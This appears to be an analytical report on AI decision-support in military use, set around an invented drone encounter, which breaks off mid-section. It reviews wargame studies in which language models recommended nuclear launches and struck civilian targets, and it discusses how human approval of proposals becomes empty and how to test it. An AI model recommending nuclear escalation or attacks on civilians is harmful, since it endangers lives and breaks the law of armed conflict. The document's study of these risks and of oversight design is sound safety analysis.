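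Touchent then told Claude Sonnet, in the winning position, which language to reason in. With an English prompt, the model launched in 40 percent of runs when given no language instruction, 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese, and 93 percent when told to reason in English. For a navy, the last figure is probably the most worrying in the experiment, because an engineer could easily add that instruction to an English-language tool without a review, and nobody would expect it to more than double the tool's recommendations for nuclear war.

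GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six places in Payne's open-ended games and in eight of eight in his games with deadlines. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, it chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers. In Touchent's game, it recommended a launch in at least 93 percent of runs under every condition. It therefore makes little sense to call GPT-5.2 restrained or aggressive without describing how the question was set up. Similarly, the makers of a planning tool can honestly report a low rate of escalation from which the navy can learn almost nothing about what the tool would propose for the patrol ship.

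### Civilian targets on the menu

Most of these experiments test how far a model would escalate, but a planning tool might also propose attacking the wrong target. Drinkall ran 90 simulations of an air war between six invented countries, with one model playing all six. He tested three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a list of 30. The list included strikes on military sites, on sites with both civilian and military uses, and on five purely civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

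At least one country struck a civilian target in 16.7 percent of the simulations with Gemini, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 66.7 percent of those with Llama. Attacking such targets violates the law of armed conflict, so no advisor has a reason to propose it.

The figures are for whole simulations, each with up to 252 choices (six countries, 14 turns, three actions). Llama's average of 3.47 civilian strikes is about 1.4 percent of those choices, and Gemini's 0.90 is under 0.4 percent. These rates are less alarming than "two-thirds of runs", but still far too high for a tool that makes proposals all day. Expected civilian casualties per strike also rose, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall took his casualty estimates for each kind of target from three past attacks, so the comparison between early and late turns is more useful than the absolute numbers.

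Drinkall's benchmark is a good way to reject models, but passing it is a weak reason to approve one, because the menu named its hospital "civilian hospital". A model could pass by avoiding targets labelled as civilian and still have proposed the school in Minab as a target, since the targeting database reportedly listed that site as a military facility.

### What a game between models can show

The experiments produced many alarming headlines about aggressive AI. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that both the alarm and the enthusiasm for automated wargames rest on a mistake. Militaries use wargames to study how people decide under pressure, and much of the value comes from the discussion afterwards, when players explain what they did. A game between language models has no human players to study, so it provides data only about the models.

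Panda and Reddie also doubt that the escalation is surprising. The famous books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while much less has been written about accepting a defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on the public texts would pick up the threats without the doubts. Panda and Reddie present this as a plausible explanation and admit that nobody can easily tell why a particular model behaves as it does.

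Their criticism is valid when the games are used to predict wars. Payne's results don't show that a human president would use tactical nuclear weapons in most crises, and he doesn't claim that they do. But whoever sets limits for the navy's planning tool needs to know how the language model inside it behaves, and Panda and Reddie say these games provide data on this.

The games leave out the staff who would review a model's proposals. In Payne's tournament, the model's choice took effect at once and the opponent was another model, so one aggressive move could set off a series of them. On the patrol ship, the captain has to approve an aggressive proposal first, and games between models can't show how often captains would do so. The games also set goals that a good staff would question. A model told to win a contest may treat a concession as a failure, whereas a captain may be happy to turn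 the ship and let the drone take pictures.

These experiments also involved larger conflicts than an encounter between a single ship and an unidentified drone. They do show that a model's choices can change with the deadline, the country named, the language used, or from one run to the next, and there is no good reason to assume that this stops when the weapon is smaller. Nobody can know how often a planning tool would wrongly propose firing at a drone until it is tested on that case.

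Panda and Reddie see better uses for language models in wargames, such as writing scenarios, helping human players think through an opponent's likely responses, and sorting the notes afterwards. The second use would also suit the patrol ship. A question such as "what if its operator has lost control?" gives the captain more to consider, whereas a ranking tends to narrow what they consider.

### Instructions that reduce escalation

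Elbaum and Panter drew the opposite lesson from the early experiments, arguing that if a model's behaviour depends so much on its settings and instructions, a user can choose better ones. They repeated part of the 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

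The researchers first changed the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. They then returned it to 1.0 and added fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to balance its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
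| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Instructing the model to write about de-escalation before it chose an action reduced violent escalation by more than 80 percent and eliminated the nuclear actions. Adding a short summary of research on escalation to the prompt reduced violent escalation by only about 8 percent. The instruction costs nothing to add, so navies have no good reason not to try it.

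Elbaum and Panter's experiment is too limited to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model, and escalation still rose over the 14 days, though more slowly. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave up everything important would have scored very well.

That last gap matters on the patrol ship because a US captain has an obligation to defend the crew. A model instructed to de-escalate could rank the option to fire lower, or leave it out, in the rare case that the drone is armed. Like the alarm settings, the instruction might suit a peacetime stand-off but not a war.

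A low temperature can also make a wrong answer look reliable, because the model gives much the same answer every time. An officer who reruns the question to check the answer will get the same mistake again and be falsely reassured.

Since one instruction can halve escalation, others may also affect it, including those written without de-escalation in mind. "Keep answers short and decisive" sounds harmless, but Touchent's result with reasoning in English suggests that nobody can tell what an instruction will do just by reading it.

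### More valid options than a human team

The US Air Force tested planning software on the everyday work of air battle staffs in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first, a two-week event in April 2025 at which companies and Air Force programmers built decision software alongside the people who would use it.

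In the second, held in July and August, six company teams and one military team wrote software to match a weapon to a target that somebody had already identified. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as the human teams, with about the same accuracy. In one case, only 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, though according to the release a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

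The third experiment, in September, is the closest to the patrol ship's planning tool, because the software had to produce whole courses of action. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports the figures for the Air Force:

| | Human teams | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Share that were viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

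These results are impressive. More than half of the human options didn't work, which counts against treating the staff's own plans as a safe standard.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) also reports that the scenario involved several services and kinds of operation that Air Force training doesn't usually cover, so the human teams had little practice at it. Organizers also had to add the effects of weather by hand.

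The Air Force evaluated its own experiments. The figures for the third experiment come from Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led it, and the release omits who judged whether an option was valid and whether the judges knew which options came from software. In the second experiment, the Air Force's own 711th Human Performance Wing collected the data on the operators. The numbers may be right, but an outside team should repeat the test before anyone bases a limit on them.

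Accounts of errors also vary. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) in the third experiment. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, published after the second experiment, reported some in the service's tests. Both accounts can be right, because the tools and tasks changed between experiments.

The DASH results don't contradict the crisis games, because the two measure different things. DASH counted a course of action as valid if it could work, so even a plan to sink a fishing boat could be valid. The software considered fuel, timing, routes and which aircraft to combine, and someone can check its answers to such questions. In the second experiment, people had already decided to destroy the target, so the software wasn't tested on whether to attack at all. In the crisis games, answers to that question changed from run to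 run.

These tools can produce more options than any commander will read. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Something has to cut those 300 down to three, and if the software's own ranking does that, the software makes most of the choice. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third experiment, found some of the outputs to be "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. Using the outputs as a starting point is easier to defend, as long as the staff has time to finish the work.

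### Before trusting a ranking

A navy can use the speed that DASH demonstrated without letting a language model decide which response to a drone comes first. It can leave range, fuel and timing to software that calculates them, but it needs stricter conditions for the choice between waiting, jamming and firing.

The navy should first test whether the ranking stays the same when details that shouldn't matter are changed. Suppose (the figures are invented) testers write the drone case in four wordings, each in two languages and with three deadlines (40 seconds, five minutes and none), making 24 versions. Running each version 30 times gives 720 answers, which software can collect ashore before the ship sails. Thirty runs are about the minimum for catching occasional bad answers. If the tool ranks firing first in one run out of ten, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is 0.9 to the power *n*,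 which first falls below 5 percent at 29 runs.

Testers should interpret a change in the ranking according to what they altered. Rewording or translating the scenario doesn't change the drone it describes, so if the tool's first choice changes, the ranking is unreliable. A shorter deadline does change the situation, and jamming may well be better than a radio call when there are 40 seconds left. In that case, experienced officers have to judge whether the new ranking makes sense. They should also judge the answers that never change, since a tool can be consistently wrong.

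If the ranking fails the test, the tool shouldn't show it. The tool can list the options from least to most forceful and leave the choice open, which level 3 in the earlier table allows. The published experiments give little reason to expect that today's models would pass. Showing the captain that the tool put jamming first in 17 out of 30 runs would be more honest than showing only "recommended: jam", but a busy captain may mistake 17 out of 30 for the probability that jamming is right.

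A simple program can enforce the earlier rule by rejecting any list that doesn't include both waiting and turning away. Including them isn't enough, because Payne's models had eight ways to give ground and never took one. The two options therefore need the same space and detail as the others, and the model shouldn't be able to rank them last with a dismissive line. The navy could write a fixed form for the option to wait, with entries for what the crew might learn in the next minute, what they could no longer do afterwards, and when they would have to decide again.

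Waiting is sometimes a terrible idea, but including it takes only one line on the screen. If a missile is 20 seconds away, the form will show that nothing useful can happen before impact, and the captain will skip it. The model should also be free to attach conditions to any option. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers in a sample of their questions, the models often combined options or added conditions, such as diplomacy with a threat in reserve. A tool limited to "jam" or "don't jam" couldn't propose "jam if it comes within 5 km and still doesn't answer".

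The last condition is that the planning tool must not set the deadline. The captain's countdown comes from a formula anyone can check, but a language model that writes "immediate action required" would set a deadline without calculating it. In Payne's scenarios, some models were told that the opportunity might not come again, and they repeated this phrase as a reason to attack.

It may be best to leave the time limit out of the model's instructions when it drafts options, and to have ordinary software flag those that would take too long. The model might then propose only slow options, so the ship can have it draft twice, with and without the time limit, and show the captain any option that appears only with the limit. If firing is one of these, the captain should know that it was proposed because of the time limit and not because of new information about the drone.

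## Designing an approval step in which a person can refuse

The captain of the patrol ship now has a list of options and a countdown, and must approve or refuse jamming the drone. The log will record the answer, but approval is only a decision if the captain could realistically have refused. To be able to refuse, the captain needs time, some evidence from outside the tool, the competence to judge that evidence, the authority to say no, and some assurance that nobody will punish a refusal.

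Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, a short opinion piece, argues that human oversight is plausible if people have their own inputs but may be illusory if they rely on the same inputs as the machine. In July 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives proposed a bill along these lines, which would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) adds that the requirement would last five years and that the second source must be "not generated exclusively by AI". That wording leaves a gap, because a report that an analyst typed up from the tool's output might qualify.

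Competence means knowing how drones usually behave in the strait and what kinds of mistakes the tool makes. Captains can keep that knowledge only by practising without the tool, because unused skills fade, as the Army found with its Patriot crews.

A navy can take away a captain's authority to refuse even if the interface keeps a refuse button. If headquarters orders captains to follow the tool unless they can show that it is wrong, they will approve, because hardly anyone can show that in five minutes. Similarly, when senior officers write procedures that tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) blames those officers rather than the operator's bias.

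Officers also notice what happens to their colleagues. The navy relieved the captain of the Stark of command after an Iraqi aircraft hit the ship in 1987 and the crew did not fire back. The captain of the Vincennes, who shot down an airliner a year later, kept his command. The cases differed in many ways, but an officer could conclude from them that holding fire is riskier for a career than firing. A navy can't exempt every refusal from consequences, because a captain who refuses out of laziness should answer for it. But it can judge approvals and refusals alike by what the captain knew at the time, and require the same paperwork for both. The counter-drone memorandum, by contrast, requires officials to explain refusals in writing.

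### How much time is left

The figures in this example are invented. The ship detects the drone at 15 km, closing at 50 metres a second. Suppose the captain has to decide before the drone is 3 km away, so that the crew has 20 seconds to act before it reaches the 2 km line used earlier for the gun. The drone takes 240 seconds to cover the 12 km between detection and the captain's deadline.

Identifying the drone takes 60 seconds, sending a warning and waiting for a reply takes another 60, and the tool takes 10 to draft its options. That leaves the captain 110 of the 240 seconds to read the options, ask a question and decide. If three drones arrive together, the captain has about 37 seconds for each.

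In general, the time for each decision is

((*D* − *d*) / *v* − *s*) / *n*,

where *D* is the distance at detection, *d* the distance by which the captain must decide, *v* the drone's speed, *s* the seconds spent on other work, and *n* the number of decisions. If the drone flies at 100 metres a second, it covers the 12 km in 120 seconds, which is less than the 130 the crew needs before the captain can even begin. The same is true of the slower drone if the radar first detects it closer than 9.5 km. A manual could still promise human approval in both cases.

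The figure of 37 seconds is also optimistic, because it holds only if the crew can identify all three drones at once. If a single lookout needs 60 seconds for each drone, identification takes 180 seconds. The warning and the tool's 10 seconds bring the total to 250 seconds, which is more time than the crew has.

A navy can do this calculation before the ship sails. If it decides that a proper review takes at least 30 seconds, the captain can handle three drones (37 seconds each) but not four (about 27). The navy should therefore decide beforehand what happens when a fourth appears. A second officer might make half the decisions, or a standing order might come into force. Without a plan, the tool will keep sending proposals, and the captain will keep approving them with less and less thought.

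### Experiments on people who receive advice

People can misuse a machine's advice by following it when it is wrong, which is automation bias, or by rejecting it when it is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Automation bias also includes failing to act because the machine raised no alarm.

The largest experiment on how much people rely on AI in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. Roughly speaking, people with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little relied on it too much, and those with the most were more balanced in how much they relied on it.

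In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. (Horowitz is the former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons, and Samotin works at West Point.)

Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice pictures, they got ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, then usually received advice they were told came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. In some rounds they described the adviser as extensively tested, and in others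 as still in testing.

The main comparison uses only the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted for age, trust in AI and other differences) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
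| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Wrong advice therefore misled the cadets about half as often as it misled the public. But wrong advice can only mislead someone who started with the right answer. If the cadets were as accurate as they had been in practice, they started with the right answer in about 200 of the rounds where the AI was wrong, and switched to the wrong answer in 20 of them, or one in ten. The same rough estimate for the public is one in three.

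Distrust of algorithms is a real problem, but the 44 percent figure for it is less reliable and probably far too high. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. The AI's advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258, and the researchers counted 229 of these (44 percent of all rounds) as rejections. If those were all real disagreements, the cadets must have started with the wrong answer in nearly nine out of ten rounds in which the advice was right, which hardly fits their practice scores. More likely, many had already given the right answer and kept it.

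Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped the cadets, but they say they can't prove it, and other explanations are possible. The public scored 52 percent in practice, which is close to chance, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation without ruling it out. The public also took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it.

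The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' greater trust in the tested adviser as a sign that their trust was well calibrated. The tested and untested advisers were wrong equally often in this experiment, although preferring a tested one would be sensible in ordinary life. One line of text on the captain's screen could therefore nearly double how often officers change their minds, so the navy should only write "extensively tested" if it tested the tool in similar conditions.

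None of these figures can be carried over to combat. The survey took about 12 minutes, and the cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit. They weren't tired or frightened, no admiral was waiting for an answer, and their mistakes couldn't kill anyone. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites research that automation bias increases under the kind of stress typical of war. But real danger might also make some people more careful, so we can't tell from the survey whether the rate would rise or fall.

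The advice was also wrong half the time, which made it less accurate than any tool a navy would install on a ship. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A captain who has seen the tool be right 200 times in a row may trust it far more than a cadet does after ten pictures. Because every participant had to look at every aircraft, the experiment couldn't measure what happens when a tool fails to flag a real threat.

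### What a reviewer prevents and what a reviewer costs

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the planning tool makes 1,000 proposals and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the mistakes approves 40 wrong proposals, while one who catches 20 percent approves 80. The manual could describe both arrangements as "a person approves every action", even though the second reviewer misses twice as many mistakes.

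Reviewers also refuse some good proposals. If each reviewer refuses 5 percent of the 900 good ones, each blocks 45. The careful reviewer then prevents 60 mistaken actions but causes 45 missed ones, so the review reduces harm only if a mistaken action is more than 45/60, or 0.75, times as harmful as a missed one. For the careless reviewer, who prevents only 20 mistaken actions, it has to be more than 45/20, or 2.25, times as harmful.

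Mistakenly jamming a stranger's drone in a peacetime stand-off could easily do enough harm to justify having a careful reviewer. But if a missile is on its way to the ship, failing to act may do a hundred times more harm than acting by mistake, and then even a careful reviewer makes things worse on average. The value of a human check therefore depends on what the machine proposes and on the reviewer's skill, which a navy has to measure.

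### Five ways to arrange the approval

| Design | Where it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | A few proposals, with enough time for each | Too many proposals turn approval into a reflex |
| Veto within a set time | Actions that do little harm if wrong, such as the standard radio warning | The machine acts even if nobody is watching |
| Approve a class of actions beforehand | Attacks by many drones, or attacks that leave only seconds | The captain approves cases without having seen them |
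| Require two people | Firing, and other actions that nobody can undo | The second person relies on the first, or both read the same screen |
| Judge first, then see the tool's answer | Decisions that leave time for a second look | It takes longer, and people may enter any answer just to see the tool's |

Most officials seem to have an approve button in mind, but there is little direct evidence for it. The cadets answered first and saw the advice afterwards, so their fairly good results are better evidence for judging first than for approving proposals.

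A veto requires someone to notice a rare mistake in a long series of acceptable actions, and people are bad at that. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. An alarm can call the captain to the screen, but the captain then needs enough time to understand the problem. There is little public evidence about how long military operators need. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a former operator of the C-RAM gun, who said that the job begins to reach "the limits of what humans can react to in a short time span".

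Eric Wesley, a retired US Army general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, defend approval beforehand in their essay for Small Wars Journal. They describe a commander who lets an autonomous system attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour inside a defined area. The commander sets how confident the system must be and when it must abort, and the system records every action. The human decision then comes before the attack, when the commander may have time to think. This approach fails if something happens that the commander didn't foresee. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy because machines process information faster than any human team. But it warns that nobody can reliably predict how trained software will behave in conditions that differ from its training.

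Requiring two people to approve a proposal works best when they judge it independently, but two people on the same bridge rarely do. If each independently catches 60 percent of mistakes, only 16 of the 100 wrong proposals get past both. If the second officer catches nothing that the first one missed, 40 get through. Two independent reviewers also refuse more of the right proposals, about 88 instead of 45, and the second review takes time. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews in a simulated flight task were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated directions and to miss events that the automation failed to report. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. It is therefore better to give the second officer a different source, such as the lookout's report, and have them answer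 before hearing what the captain thinks.

There is better support for having officers make their own judgment before they see the AI's proposal. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked people to make meals healthier with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simply adding explanations did. Participants liked them less, and officers may press for the removal of a step that annoys them. The results also may not carry over to military decisions such as whether to jam a drone, which are very different from choosing a healthier ingredient.

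On the patrol ship, the captain could take about ten seconds to pick "wait", "turn away", "jam" or "fire" before the tool displays its options. If the tool's list then leads the captain to switch, the screen should prompt the captain to enter the new fact that caused the change. The first choice still isn't fully independent, because the software has already labelled the object and drawn its path. The navy can reduce this influence by having the lookout describe the drone before the label appears.

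The designs can be combined. For one to three drones, the captain would judge first and approve each use of the jammer. Firing would also need a second officer with a separate source of information. If four or more drones arrived, the order the captain signed earlier in the day would apply, within its limits on area, time and frequencies. Only the radio warning would use a veto.

### Meaningful human control

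People who worry about empty approvals often ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase states have argued about since 2014. It came up again on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US House of Representatives. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, warned of the "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" and explicitly included decision support systems. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. This was the hearing Oliverio reported on, where witnesses doubted that human approval is enough.

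The organizations behind the testimony want human control over more than the decision to fire. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June, says that militaries are bringing AI into decisions about what to target, what force to use and how much civilian harm to accept. A planning tool that is not itself a weapon can affect all three decisions.

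Joe Chapa, the witness from the University of Massachusetts Boston, argued in 2024 that people should stop saying "human in the loop". DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, builds on that argument by pointing out that the term sets no minimum for what the person must understand or do, so someone asleep at the controls counts as in the loop. He also cites legal scholars who list nine reasons for putting a person there, including correcting errors, slowing the machine down, taking the blame and preserving a job. A person can take the blame or keep a job without being able to refuse anything, so a navy that wants a captain to catch errors has to state that purpose and design the approval step for it.

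DiNapoli compares four definitions of meaningful human control. The strictest, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, requires the commander to be fully aware of the target area, to have enough time to deliberate and to have a quick way to stop the attack. The captain of the patrol ship could never meet it, because nobody on board knows who is flying the drone. The Center for a New American Security asks for an informed, conscious decision, enough information to ensure that the decision is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators. The campaign group Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross also want predictable technology and the ability to intervene.

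DiNapoli rejects the demand that a person always be able to intervene, since many countries already use defensive weapons that act too quickly for anyone to do so. He proposes that control is generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes. He thinks the Pentagon already applies a similar standard in a disjointed way, although the US government has repeatedly rejected the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. His standard is useful because it covers target nomination as well as weapons, but it is too weak for a drone that is five minutes away. A captain who understood and shaped a standing order in the morning could meet the standard and still be unable to stop the jammer when the lookout sees that the drone is carrying a camera instead of a bomb. A person should be able to intervene whenever there is time to do so.

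Wesley and Poynton put the case against requiring approval most forcefully. They imagine an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and is under fire, with seconds to confirm what the system has already found. They say the operator's click might reassure the public but could become a ritual. They also quote a former Army commander who recalled that a tank gunner could count as ready for battle after correctly identifying 80 percent of vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 percent. If a slow or tired person makes more mistakes than the machine, requiring that person's approval could kill people.

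Wesley and Poynton are right that human approval isn't safe merely because it is human, and the earlier arithmetic shows how a reviewer can add to the harm. But the 98.8 percent score is for recognizing vehicles, and experimental results often fall when the enemy uses camouflage or decoys. There is no such score for working out why a drone is approaching. Wesley and Poynton also limit their proposal by asking for the strongest direct human review when systems operate in populated areas or select people as targets. They would allow more autonomy against clearly defined military equipment.

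So the two sides disagree more about when people should exercise control than about whether they should. The timing should depend on how much a person could still learn after giving approval. An enemy tank in a mapped battle area is much the same target at the end of the hour as at the start. In the strait, the captain can learn nearly everything there is to learn about this drone only in the last four minutes, and would have to give any earlier approval without that information.

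The House bill leaves open whether a person must approve lethal force or only be able to stop it. In *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Don Beyer says the bill would ensure that a human "always remains in the loop" when lethal force is involved. But the bill requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", a person who only watches and can press "cancel" might be enough. Sofia Guerra of the campaign group Win Without War, who supports the bill, warns in the same announcement about "rubber-stamp approvals".

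### Who answers for a mistake

In August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, killing ten sailors. In its first report, the navy blamed the crew for complacency and for not knowing their equipment. The navy charged the captain with homicide, though he eventually pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty instead. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely. The crew was using a mode that let other stations take over the steering, and lost track of which station had control. DiNapoli cites reporting that nobody responsible for developing or installing the system faced any known consequences.

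The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the designers and managers. An approval button can make it easy to blame the operator, because it links each mistake to the one person who approved it.

A fairer inquiry would ask who could have prevented the error. Suppose the patrol ship jams a drone that turns out to belong to a rescue service. If the lookout reported the drone's markings and the captain ignored them, the captain should answer for it. If the captain had eight seconds to decide and no lookout, whoever allowed the tool to send proposals at that rate is mainly responsible. If the classifier was never trained or tested on rescue drones, the office that accepted its test results has to explain why it did so. Several people may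 share the fault, and sharing it doesn't excuse any of them.

The navy should name a person for each of these duties before the ship sails. The House bill would have the Pentagon identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping the use of force. Adding the people who approve the tool's settings would be sensible, because a captain can't fix a bad countdown during an encounter. But the captain must remain responsible for the decisions they actually control. If everyone who designed or approved the tool shares the blame for everything, a captain could approve whatever it proposes and blame the designers afterwards.

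### Signs of empty approval in the records

An inspector can check the logs for three warning signs: captains agree with nearly every proposal, approve very quickly, or never refuse. None of these proves that captains are approving proposals without considering them.

A careful reviewer will agree with almost every proposal if the tool is nearly always right, so the inspector needs an expected number of refusals to compare with the log. In the invented example, a careful reviewer refuses about 105 of 1,000 proposals, 60 of them wrong and 45 right. If the log shows only three refusals, either the tool is much better than it appeared in testing or the reviewer is approving proposals without reviewing them.

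Review times need a similar comparison. A 60-word proposal takes about 15 seconds to read. A captain who approves it after four seconds probably hasn't read it, unless they had been watching the drone and had already decided. Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds reviewing each name from Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong. A minimum reading time wouldn't ensure that the captain reads the proposal, because they can wait for the button to become active without reading. Recording whether the captain opened another source or spoke to the lookout is more useful.

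A log may show no refusals because the software has no way to record them. Some captains refuse by ignoring the proposal, which the software records as a timeout. The screen should have separate entries for "refused", "asked for more evidence" and "no answer", and refusing should take no more clicks than approving.

The navy also has to keep a record of what the captain saw. In a letter about President Trump's use of chatbots, two House Democrats asked how the White House retains the systems' inputs and outputs. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that they cited a near-miss in which the US military prepared to intercept a misidentified ship, which they said could have started a war with China. The most valuable record of such a case would show who noticed the mistake and what they were looking at. The patrol ship's log should therefore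 store exactly what the screen showed, the captain's first and final answers, and the time of each answer.

The best test is to plant proposals known to be wrong and see whether reviewers catch them, rather than rely on ordinary logs. Airport security software does this when it sometimes inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag to check whether the screener notices. In a simulator, the navy can mix 20 wrong proposals into a few hundred others. A reviewer who catches 60 percent would find about 12 of them, and one who catches 20 percent would find about four. The simulator should include tired crews and several drones at once, since approval is most likely to become a habit under those conditions.

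If captains catch few of the planted mistakes, the navy can reduce the number of proposals, allow more time for each or add a separate source of evidence, and then repeat the test. If the results still don't improve, it should stop counting the approval as a safeguard. It would then have to set the limit on the jammer as if the jammer switched itself on.

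## Who may set and change the limit

The patrol ship's jammer needs the captain's approval each time it transmits. That limit might come from a statute, a fleet order, the supplier's contract or a software setting. Even a careful captain offers little protection if someone else can change the limit without the captain knowing.

### Four places to fix a limit

| Where the limit is | Who can change it | How fast | Who would notice |
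|---|---|---|---|
| Law | In the US, normally Congress and the president together | Months or years | Anyone who reads the new text, though government lawyers can reinterpret the old text in secret |
| Military orders | The defense secretary, and commanders within their own authority | Minutes for an order to a ship, months for a directive | Whoever receives the order, but not the public if it is secret |
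| The supplier's contract | Both sides by agreement, and either can refuse new terms | Weeks or months | Officials and lawyers on the two sides, but probably not the crew |
| The software | Anyone with access to the settings, connections or model | Seconds for a setting | Possibly nobody, unless the software records changes or someone tests it |

Limits that should hold in every situation are best set by law, because law is the hardest to change. But law is too slow and too general to set how long a jammer may transmit in a particular strait. An order can set that limit, though the office that issued it can cancel it the same day.

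Only the software physically stops the jammer. The other three depend on people knowing and obeying the rule. The navy should therefore write the limit into an order, have the software enforce it, and check regularly that the two match.

Of the four, only a contract gives an outside party a say in the limit. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether a supplier should have that say.

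### The Anthropic dispute

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026). US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude, so it might never have found out if the department broke these terms. It also couldn't alter a model after delivering it.

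In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services.

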